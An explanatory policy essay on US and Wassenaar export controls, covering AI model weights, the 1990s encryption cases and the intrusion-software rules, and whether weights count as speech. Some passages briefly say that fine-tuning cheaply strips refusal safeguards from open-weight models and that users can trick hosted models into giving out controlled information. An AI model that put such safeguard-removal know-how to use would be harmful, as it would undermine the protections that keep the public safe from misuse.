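# Export controls on AI model weights as a limit on offensive cyber capability

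## How export controls work and why model weights became a candidate

Export controls require government permission before certain goods, software or knowledge leave the country. In the United States they began with arms sales and spread to commercial goods during the Second World War (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Many now cover dual-use items, such as semiconductors and encryption, which have civilian uses but can also serve an army or a weapons programme. In January 2025 the US government added the weights of the most capable artificial intelligence models to the controlled items. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run and alter the model. The government announced the end of that control four months later, then returned to the subject in June 2026 with an order against two models made by the AI company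 Anthropic.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, issued its January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), partly because of hacking. BIS relied on an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could "support powerful offensive cyber operations" and help with weapons of mass destruction, military and intelligence work, and mass surveillance.

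Offensive cyber work includes finding flaws in software, writing exploits (programs that turn a flaw into unauthorised access) and working through the many steps between the first machine an attacker enters and the data or system the attacker wants. NTIA's *Public Safety*, from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, examined two dangers of freely downloadable models: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and help with offensive cyber operations through automated flaw-finding. Defenders need much the same skills, since a company has to find the flaws in its own software before it can fix them. A ban on the ability itself would take it away from defenders too, so the debate has mostly been about who may hold the models.

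### A file that is cheap to copy and expensive to run

Developers train a model by starting from arbitrary numbers and having computers adjust them, over a vast number of arithmetic operations, until the model's outputs are good. The final numbers, called weights, are stored in a file. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, a guide to the January 2025 rule by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes them as numerical parameters that define the model's internal logic. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

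Running a large model requires specialised hardware. The computer has to pass its input through the weights for every fragment of text it produces, so that terabyte has to sit in fast memory beside processors that can do very many multiplications at once. Cremean describes the suitable hardware as energy-efficient chips with large memory and parallel processing, linked together in data centres. Small models run on a single ordinary machine, but the most capable ones do not. Still, running a model takes far less computation than training it, and someone who obtains the weights does not need to do the training. Export controllers are interested in the file because it contains the result of an enormous computation and a person can carry or send it.

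The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model. Customers send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse requests, keep logs, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, users can run and modify such a model without oversight by the developer.

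A developer that has published a model's weights can take down its download page, but it cannot reach the copies other people have made. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight release irreversible because users can copy, modify, host and redistribute the model where the developer can neither see nor influence them.

Safeguards also hold up poorly once a model's weights are published. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a downloader can undo this with further training, called fine-tuning, which needs little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make open models resistant to misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned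 to disable safeguards, and concludes that protections against tampering can at best make it onerous. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. Removing refusals gives the user whatever hacking ability the model already had but does not add to it, so the danger of a release depends on that existing ability.

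According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one, because the closed model's provider would restrict and monitor the same probing on its servers.

### The order of a US licence decision

Three US departments restrict dealings with foreigners. The Treasury runs financial sanctions, the State Department licenses arms exports, and the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), regulates dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person may export without a licence unless the regulations state otherwise.

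To find out whether they do, an exporter needs the five facts listed in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) sets out the decision on one page, and the steps below describe it in somewhat more detail.

1. The exporter asks whether the item is subject to the EAR at all. Everything located in the United States is, as is everything of US origin wherever it now lies, and some foreign-made items. Items that another agency controls exclusively fall outside, and so does most published software and technology.
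2. If the item is subject to the EAR, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The exporter may classify the item alone or ask BIS to do it, but a wrong classification is no defence. An item that fits no entry gets the label EAR99.
3. The entry gives one or more reasons for control. ECCN 6A007, for instance, carries three: national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism.
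4. The exporter takes those reasons to the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons. An X where the destination meets the reason means that the export needs a licence. A few entries bypass the chart and state their own requirement, and embargoed countries have separate rules.
5. Next come the end user and the end use. These checks cover EAR99 items too, so an unlisted product can still need a licence if the recipient or the purpose is a prohibited one. An exporter who sees a warning sign, such as a customer declining the installation and testing that normally come with a product, has a duty to ask questions.
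6. If the export needs a licence, the exporter looks for a licence exception, a standing permission for exports that meet stated conditions. Without one, the exporter must apply to BIS or drop the transaction. No exception overrides an order denying a named person export privileges.

If a Californian developer wants to copy its closed weights to a data centre abroad, the EAR apply because the file is in the United States. A file that fits no entry on the control list is classified as EAR99, and the developer may send it to most of the world, provided the recipient and the purpose raise no problem. In January 2025, BIS created an entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, which applied at first to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The White House's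 *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that the rule did not inhibit the release of open weights in any way. A developer could therefore need permission to send weights to a single foreign company but not to publish them.

Without publishing a rule, BIS can also tell a single company that named items need a licence, using what practitioners call an is-informed letter. For foreign-made items, the EAR let officials give this notice orally if written notice follows within two working days.

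### Exports that cross no border, and foreign goods under US rules

The word "export" covers more than shipment. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a person who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to the foreign national's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting the foreign national inspect the material, or discussing it with them, can count as a release. The definition excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

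AI companies face this problem internally because foreign nationals make up a substantial part of their technical staff. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that employees may use internal models that are more capable than the public versions and have fewer guardrails, and may obtain controlled information from them. The article proposes technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, the company logs who uses the system, screens staff and restricts access.

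Storing unclassified technology or software on a foreign server does not count as an export if the company has encrypted it end to end to a set standard and does not deliberately keep it in a country under a US arms embargo. But giving someone a password or decryption key, knowing that it will release the contents, requires the same authorisation as giving them the contents. Applying the control when someone hands over the key is sensible for weights, which are only data.

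US rules also cover some products made in other countries, either because they contain American content or because they were made with American tools. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product is normally subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a small group of the most restricted destinations. For some sensitive items, any amount is enough.

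The foreign direct product rule bases US jurisdiction on how an item was made. A product made entirely abroad can fall under the EAR if its makers used specified US technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. In January 2025, BIS wrote a version for AI. It covered weights under 4E091 that a developer had produced abroad in a facility built on controlled advanced chips or computers, whatever the weights' destination, including models that had since been fine-tuned or compressed. The text was still in the regulations in August 2026, although BIS had told its officers in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. On paper, the US could therefore claim authority over a model that no American had worked on, but only because of the chips used, so a developer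 with chips from outside that supply chain would not have been covered.

### Weights, hosted access and computing power

A state that wants to limit who benefits from a model can control the weights, access to the model on its developer's servers, or the computing power needed to train or run it. These controls stop different things, though people often discuss them together as "AI export controls".

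Controls on model weights aim to prevent people from using a model independently of its developer. Someone who has the weights can run the model without monitoring, remove its safeguards, adapt it for their own purposes, and study it to build a competing model.

Hosted access gives users none of that independence, but it can still pass on capability. Just Security describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading US developers. The testers asked plain questions about categories of arms on the US Munitions List, without trying to get round safeguards, and every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. They did not build anything to check the answers, so the tests are better evidence of a legal problem than of a military one. Similarly, a customer who gets a hosted model to write a working exploit can use it without having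 the weights.

Regulating access is awkward, though, because export law expects an exporter to know who is receiving what, and users can lie about who and where they are. Just Security argues that the company offering the model is probably the legal exporter of the model's answers, even when a user has tricked the model into giving them. BIS had issued no authoritative guidance on this point when the article appeared. The company can still monitor its customers and cut them off, but it loses that power once the weights leave its control.

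Computing power depends on physical chips, which officials can count. The January 2025 rule set quotas on advanced chips for most countries, with special authorisations for approved data centres. Chip controls slow the training of new models and limit how many copies of a stolen or downloaded model someone can run at once. They are blunt because telecoms companies and banks use the same chips, and the White House said it wanted to keep that use open. They do little to restrict models small enough to run on hardware people already own.

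### The theory of an indirect limit

No treaty limits how much hacking ability a state may build, and customs officers cannot inspect for it. The argument for weight controls is that they might limit this ability indirectly by keeping an important input scarce, much as controls on enrichment equipment do for nuclear weapons. If the ability to find security flaws and carry out intrusions comes increasingly from a few very capable models, and the holders of those models' weights guard them and supervise their use, then fewer governments and criminal groups will gain that ability than if the weights circulated. The others would have to rely on weaker models or on skilled people, who are in short supply.

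An export control on model weights works only if the trusted holders keep thieves out, do not publish the weights, and stop customers from getting the same help through hosted access. The control also fails if a comparable model is available elsewhere, a problem export lawyers call foreign availability. Congress anticipated this problem. Before controlling an emerging technology under the 2018 Act, officials must consider its development in foreign countries, the control's effect on domestic development, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread abroad. Cremean applies these tests to AI and concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, partly because the United States cannot curtail development outside its jurisdiction.

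That objection is strongest when one country acts alone. If the other states able to produce such models also restricted their release, there would be fewer sources of substitutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives some reason to think they might. It treats the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest between countries, since the models spread across borders and no single developer can control them. But the document sets research priorities, and a shared interest in studying the risk falls far short of an agreement to restrict the release of weights.

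## Encryption controls in the 1990s and the legal status of published code

The US government had earlier tried to control the export of another kind of easily copied file, encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until 1996, the State Department licensed its export as a munition, under the same regulations as weapons. The department was concerned about intelligence gathering, and one of its senior officials, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), warned that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep information from the United States.

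In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, where BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, regulated it as a dual-use item. Encryption software still generally needed a licence for every destination except Canada, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It was also excluded from several exceptions open to other software, including those for publicly available programs and for programs already available from foreign sources. Putting a program on a website counted as exporting it unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners out.

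The rules did not cover source code, the form of a program that people write and read, when it was printed on paper. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, learned in 1997 that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. Supporters of PGP, an encryption program by Philip Zimmermann, used this gap by printing its source code in books, shipping the books to Europe and scanning the pages there. Zimmermann had earlier faced a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software on the internet. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, which would have closed the gap but required licences to export such books.

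The government gave up most of these controls in 2000. In January it let people post publicly available source code online if they told officials where to find it. In October it loosened the rules again, describing the changes as promoting electronic commerce, supporting law enforcement and national security, and protecting privacy (Federal Register, 2000). The Ninth Circuit had observed in 1999 that ordinary people were sending credit card and bank details over insecure networks. Encryption could protect those details, so controls meant to keep it from adversaries were also keeping it from people who needed it for defence.

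### Whether source code is speech

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle partly to show that the rules were absurd. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is very hard to reverse. Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption system. Its source code took up fewer than four printed pages and did not include the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own. The State Department still told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, and at first it claimed control over his academic paper too. He sued under the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech.

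In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The panel first had to decide whether source code is a form of expression. Cryptographers had testified that they use it to state their methods precisely and let colleagues test them, and the majority compared this to the way mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code can also control a computer, and that its rules targeted this function, not ideas. The majority replied that a computer cannot use source code until someone compiles it into object code, and that expression does not lose its protection because it is partly functional.

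That made the licence requirement a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts presume such rules unconstitutional. The panel applied *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship. Under *Freedman*, a licensing scheme may delay speech only for a short, specified time, a court must review the restraint promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case.

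The encryption rules gave officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but set no deadline for the President. No court could review the final decision. The officials' only standard was whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The panel found that the scheme gave officials boundless discretion and failed the first two *Freedman* requirements. It did not decide whether the third applied. It also noted a very narrow exception for publications that would directly and immediately imperil national security, but the government had not tried to use that exception.

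Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought source code was more like conduct than speech. He argued that most people who receive encryption code want to encrypt messages with it, and that few can read it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to his own academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

The majority stressed that its holding was narrow. It said that much software is not expressive and gave no opinion on object code. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999), but they never ruled on it. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have cited it widely, as Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

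Junger's case produced a firmer precedent. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and some neighbouring states, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score. The judges said courts should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. Under the test they described, called intermediate scrutiny, a restriction on speech must further an important government interest, and the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them "in a direct and material way". The judges accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but found that the record did not settle whether it did in this case. They sent the case back to the lower court because the Commerce Department had just changed its rules.

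Under this test, foreign availability would be a constitutional problem for a control on weights, as well as a practical one. If attackers can download a comparable model from abroad, the government will struggle to show that blocking an American model reduces the harm.

Courts can still restrict the distribution of code that they recognize as speech. Rozenshtein cites *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another appeals court applied the First Amendment to a program that unlocked DVDs but upheld an order against distributing it. The court treated the order as a regulation that was unrelated to the program's content and affected speech only incidentally.

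### What export law treats as published

The export rules also give publishers some protection. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. Weights that anyone may download and pass on therefore qualify, and the January 2025 rule did not apply to published weights. Weights given only to approved researchers do not count as published.

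The exclusion has two exceptions, which show that officials can narrow it. One is for encryption software, which stays under the EAR after publication unless it meets extra conditions, though these are now light. Someone who publishes encryption source code has to email its web address to BIS and the National Security Agency only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. Published object code is also outside the EAR if the matching source code qualifies. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives free apps posted online as a common example of publicly available items. The old broad definition of an export still applies to encryption software that remains controlled. BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* includes downloading such software, or causing someone to download it, in that definition.

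The second exception covers files for making guns. Since 2020, a file posted online has remained subject to the EAR if it is ready to go into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool and produce a firearm or its frame or receiver. This is the closer model for weights because it covers files based on what a machine can do with them, regardless of what a reader might learn. BIS could write a similar rule for the weights of models with dangerous cyber abilities, but it is less certain that the rule would survive a First Amendment challenge.

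### Whether weights are speech

Snuffle fitted on four pages, while a model with a trillion weights would fill 200 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page. Rozenshtein bases his case on this difference in readability. Even a skilled engineer cannot tell what a list of weights means without running the model or analysing it with a computer. People mostly use weights to make a machine do something, so he places them with object code, outside the First Amendment's normal protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of licensing AI models, also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

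The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment might limit how the government can restrict open models (CDT, 2024). Rozenshtein's reply borrows from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the lock, and that almost anything would count as speech if this were enough to make the lock speech. In a joint letter led with Mozilla, the digital rights group also warned that export controls on publishing weights could hinder scientific dialogue. This concern has some merit because researchers who study how models work internally need the weights, but it supports access for researchers better than release to everyone.

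An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, goes further, arguing that large language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that courts apply. The article admits that this is contestable and does not say that AI is beyond regulation.

The better argument for protection may rest on the rights of people who use models. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. He adds that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and shape a model's guardrails. If he is right, restricting weights could be unconstitutional because it cuts people off from the outputs, even if the weights are not speech.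 Rozenshtein accepts part of this, noting that the government could not ban a video game just because its object code is unprotected. But he answers that most people use models hosted by someone else and do not need the weights. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that open-weight models are surging in popularity, which makes Rozenshtein's answer weaker now than it was in 2024.

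Other writers doubt that AI models' outputs are speech in the usual sense. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's opinion is hard to see as a communication from one human to another, because the chatbot's developers and users may all reject that opinion. The article still accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

The most relevant recent ruling concerns a New Jersey ban on giving unlicensed people the files for 3D-printing a pistol. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, held that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". According to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article on the decision, the court set out a new five-factor test for telling the two kinds apart. Someone who challenges a restriction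 must give facts showing that the regulated use of the code communicates ideas, as The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* explains. Defense Distributed, which published the files, had not done so. In April the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*), and the company then asked the Supreme Court to say when the First Amendment protects code.

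Under the Third Circuit's approach, a university group that published weights with a paper on how the model works would have a fair claim. A company that released weights for customers to run would have a weaker claim, though it could still invoke its users' right to the outputs.

As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether model weights are speech or which test a control on them must pass. Courts also had not decided whether a right to use a model includes a right to its weights, or whether the risk of cyberattacks could satisfy the narrow national security exception. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, but the ruling was based on the Pentagon punishing the company for its criticism, according to the Associated Press article *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Because the company's public statements are plainly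 speech, the ruling offers little guidance on the legal status of its weights.

Cremean expects courts to uphold agency decisions on exports, but Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Both could be right, since a court may accept BIS's judgement that a model is dangerous and still object to how BIS stops people from publishing it.

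### Licensing under legal uncertainty

Vagle argues that any regime for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The faults that the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules suggest that these protections could require BIS to publish its criteria, such as a measured level of cyber ability, and to decide by a fixed deadline. A developer could quickly challenge a refusal in court, where the government would have to prove its case. An is-informed letter fits poorly with these protections because it needs no published rule.

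These protections need not weaken a control much. A short delay sets a developer back a few weeks, whereas nobody can recall weights after their release, so the government could accept a deadline and still prevent most of the harm it fears. Proof would be harder, because officials would have to test the model before its release and show a judge that it adds something to what attackers can already download.

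## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2017

The United States sets much of its export control list jointly with other governments through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use items. In December 2013 the members added tools for breaking into computers and phones to the list. This is the closest precedent for a joint control on AI models with offensive cyber abilities, because governments tried to restrict software according to what it can do to someone else's computer. The wording covered security researchers as well as spyware companies, and the members did not correct it until 2017.

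### Consensus without a treaty

Wassenaar's members keep a list of arms and a list of dual-use items, both dating from 1996. They revise the lists every December and change an entry only by consensus, so a single state can block an addition or removal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) explains that members should then implement the changes as soon as possible. Common rules keep companies in one member state from losing sales to competitors in another.

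Hinck (2018) points out in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the group cannot make its control lists legally binding on members. Each government writes the entries into its own law and decides its own licence applications. A government that follows the list must require a licence for a listed item, but it may grant that licence to almost any buyer.

The Wassenaar Arrangement had 41 members in 2013, including the United States, Russia and every EU state except Cyprus. India became the 42nd in December 2017. As a member, Russia can veto changes. China, which is not on the membership list in cyberwar.nl's *“Intrusion software” now export-controlled as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013), has neither a vote nor a commitment to follow the control lists. Some non-members follow them anyway. Israeli law, for example, adopts Wassenaar's controls automatically.

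### The sales that prompted the controls

During the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western commercial software to spy on dissidents. Human rights organisations sued a French company for supplying the Libyan government with equipment that activists said enabled the torture of dissidents. In Britain, Privacy International and other groups pressed the government to restrict sales of software for intercepting email, instant messages and webcam data. The British and French governments then negotiated two additions to the dual-use list, one for intrusion software and one for systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole network.

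Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold a typical product of the first kind to police and intelligence agencies. Such a product consists of a malicious program, which hides on the target's phone or computer and collects data, and a platform, which the customer uses to build, deliver and control that program. The 2013 text treats these two parts very differently.

### What the 2013 text controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015) contains the definition of intrusion software that members agreed in 2013. To meet it, software must be specially designed or modified either to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. Sandboxing, for example, is a countermeasure that confines a program so that it cannot affect the rest of the system.

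The software must also extract data from the device, change system or user data, or alter the normal course of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. Many exploits do the last of these. The definition leaves out debuggers, tools for reverse engineering, software that enforces copyright restrictions, and software that owners install to track their devices.

Intrusion software does not itself need a licence under the list. The licence requirement falls on the items around it:

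| Entry | What needs a licence |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed or modified for the same tasks |
| 4.E.1.a | Technology, meaning technical know-how, for developing, producing or using those systems and that software |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software itself |

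In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), John King, a British export control official, gave two reasons for not requiring a licence for intrusion software itself. Each piece of intrusion software is different, which makes it hard to list. And if it needed a licence, anyone who took an infected laptop abroad might be breaking export law without knowing it.

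That reasoning supports a control on platforms, but entry 4.E.1.c went further. An exporter needed a licence to explain how to write an exploit, though not to send the finished exploit abroad. Collin Anderson, writing for Access Now in 2015, thought people misunderstood the controls partly because the definition of intrusion software was separate from the entries that used it. Readers could easily mistake the definition for a list of banned programs. But even on a careful reading, 4.E.1.c covered a good deal of security research.

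Like the EAR, Wassenaar exempts published technology and software, which its lists call "in the public domain". King's examples of items that needed a licence were penetration-testing software, which companies use to find weaknesses by attacking their own networks, and a commercial malware toolkit for police. In his reading, the controls did not cover open-source penetration-testing software, malware samples or bug bounty reports, which companies pay researchers to send them about flaws in their products. But the 2013 text had no exemption for private reports of flaws, so researchers had to rely on officials interpreting it as King did.

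### A researcher reports a flaw

Suppose a researcher in Germany finds a flaw in a router made by a South Korean company and wants to help the company fix it. She prepares a description of the flaw, a proof of concept (a short program that uses the flaw to run a harmless command on the router), an explanation of how the program gets past the router's defences, and a tool that builds versions of the program for other router models and delivers them.

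The proof of concept probably counts as intrusion software, because it defeats a protection and makes the router run outside instructions. She may therefore send it without a licence. Her explanation is technology for developing intrusion software, so it needs a licence under 4.E.1.c. The tool needs one under 4.D.4, because she designed it to generate and deliver exploits. The description of the flaw is the hardest to classify, because the company needs it to repair the router but an attacker could use it to start developing an exploit.

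If she posts all four on an open website instead, they enter the public domain and fall outside the controls. Attackers could then use them before the company had a fix ready. The 2013 text required a licence only for the more responsible course, and the flaw would stay unfixed while she waited for it.

### The American proposal and its critics

In May 2015 BIS proposed to add the 2013 entries to US export rules, and the proposal went beyond the Wassenaar text in several respects. Companies would have needed a licence to export the listed items anywhere except Canada. Almost no licence exceptions would have applied, and software sold to the general public would have lost the exemption that Wassenaar's lists allow. BIS could also have asked applicants for the relevant parts of their source code.

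BIS stated in the notice that the entries covered penetration-testing products, and that technology for developing intrusion software included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It would have looked favourably on applications to export to most foreign branches of US companies, to business partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have judged other applications case by case, considering human rights among other factors.

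BIS would normally have refused a licence for products that had or supported rootkits or zero-day exploits. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. This was also a problem for honest penetration testers, because a good testing tool lets its user add new exploits and so arguably supports zero-days.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and it asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research. The online notice (BIS, 2015) shows 264 comments, while *Information Security Controls* (BIS, 2021) gives the total as almost 300. BIS also took comments by email and on paper, which may explain the difference.

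According to the 2021 document, the comments mainly complained that the entries covered more than their drafters intended, that licensing would burden legitimate security business, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Hinck names the security companies Symantec and FireEye and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, among the critics. The companies said the definition covered ordinary security products, since some of these hook into other programs and change how they run. Under the deemed-export rule, a researcher might have needed a licence to discuss an exploit with a foreign colleague in the next office.

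Software could meet the definition without needing a licence, so the complaint about ordinary security products was weaker than it sounded. The complaint about research was much stronger because BIS had said that the rule covered research. An early analysis on Just Security had warned that states would struggle to write rules that covered FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, without also covering automatic updaters and information about vulnerabilities.

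Far fewer comments dealt with the other 2013 addition, on internet surveillance systems. That entry covers only products that analyse traffic on a network as large as a national backbone, extract and index its contents, and are designed both to search for individuals and to map their relationships. A company can easily tell that its ordinary network equipment does not do all of this. The definition of intrusion software, by contrast, joined broad alternatives with "or", so many more products and pieces of research might have met it.

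### Four years to correct the wording

BIS dropped the proposal. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced in a letter that the United States had instead proposed to the other Wassenaar members that they remove the control on technology for developing intrusion software (quoted in Maurer 2016). The other members did not agree.

The members did narrow the entries for platforms. These had covered systems and software for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it, and now covered those for its "command and control". A tool that merely exchanges data with malware, perhaps to study it, fits the new wording less well than a console that directs spyware on someone's phone. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for the 2016 lists shows that the members amended both entries in 2016, not in December 2017 as Hinck states.

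In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The notes define these as processes for sharing information about flaws and about attacks. Another note exempted software that only delivers updates, provided the system's owner or administrator authorises them. Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017) explains that this exemption does not cover updates that turn a product into intrusion software or a platform for it. Governments kept the right to check that exporters were using the exemptions properly.

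The German researcher could now send her description and explanation to the router company without a licence. Her tool for building and delivering exploits would still need one, because the disclosure exemption covers technology but not the software in entry 4.D.4. CyberScoop therefore somewhat overstated the change when it reported, citing Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the US delegation, that people doing this work would no longer need a licence to sell or share their tools abroad. The definition of intrusion software stayed as broad as before.

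The United States adopted the corrected entries only in a rule that took effect in January 2022, together with a licence exception for most destinations.

### Hacking Team's licence

According to the Export Law Blog (2015), the EU adopted the 2013 entries in October 2014 and applied them from January 2015. Much still depended on the national authority, as Italy's treatment of Hacking Team shows.

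Before the EU rules took effect, the Italian economy ministry required Hacking Team to apply for permission for each export because of human rights concerns. It used a catch-all power, which lets officials require a licence for an unlisted product. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* recounts that the company drew on its contacts among senior officials and warned that the requirement could destroy it. In April 2015, three months after the EU-wide control began, the ministry gave the company a global licence.

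This licence let Hacking Team sell its software in 46 countries without further approval. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among them. The company's individual sales therefore faced less scrutiny under the new international control than under the earlier Italian measure.

Later in 2015, hackers published Hacking Team's internal files. At the end of March 2016 the ministry revoked the company's global licence, as Motherboard's *Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware* reported. The company again had to seek individual licences for sales outside the EU. Its spokesman said it expected to receive them, according to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016).

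Defenders of the controls can find support in this history, because licensing gave a government some say over a trade that had largely escaped oversight. A company that needs a licence must tell officials about its products and customers, and officials can refuse a sale or withdraw permission when new facts come out. In a 2013 statement published by IFEX, Privacy International cautiously welcomed the additions as a foundation for later work. Yet the Italian ministry approved sales to 46 countries when it already knew of the human rights concerns. The control allowed the ministry to stop sales but gave it little reason to block a domestic company from selling.

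Some supporters of the controls opposed the American proposal. In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), Privacy International objected that it lacked strong and clear protections for research. Hinck also notes that human rights and internet freedom groups joined the industry in opposing it. The 2017 text met much of this criticism by exempting researchers' reports while keeping the control on surveillance platforms. Some who wanted stricter oversight of sales were still dissatisfied. Reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern governments continued, and the European Commission (2016) proposed new export rules aimed partly at human rights abuses.

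### From intrusion software to model weights

Wassenaar's members defined intrusion software by what it does, but ordinary security work involves many of the same actions. Defining dangerous model weights by function would cause a related problem. A general-purpose model that writes excellent exploits falls outside entry 4.D.4 because it is not specially designed to write them. A model fine-tuned to write exploits comes closer to the entry's wording, although it is unclear whether weights count as software under the list. On this reading, the entry could cover a weak specialised model and miss a much stronger general one. BIS avoided this problem in January 2025 by setting its threshold in training compute, which measures hacking ability only indirectly.

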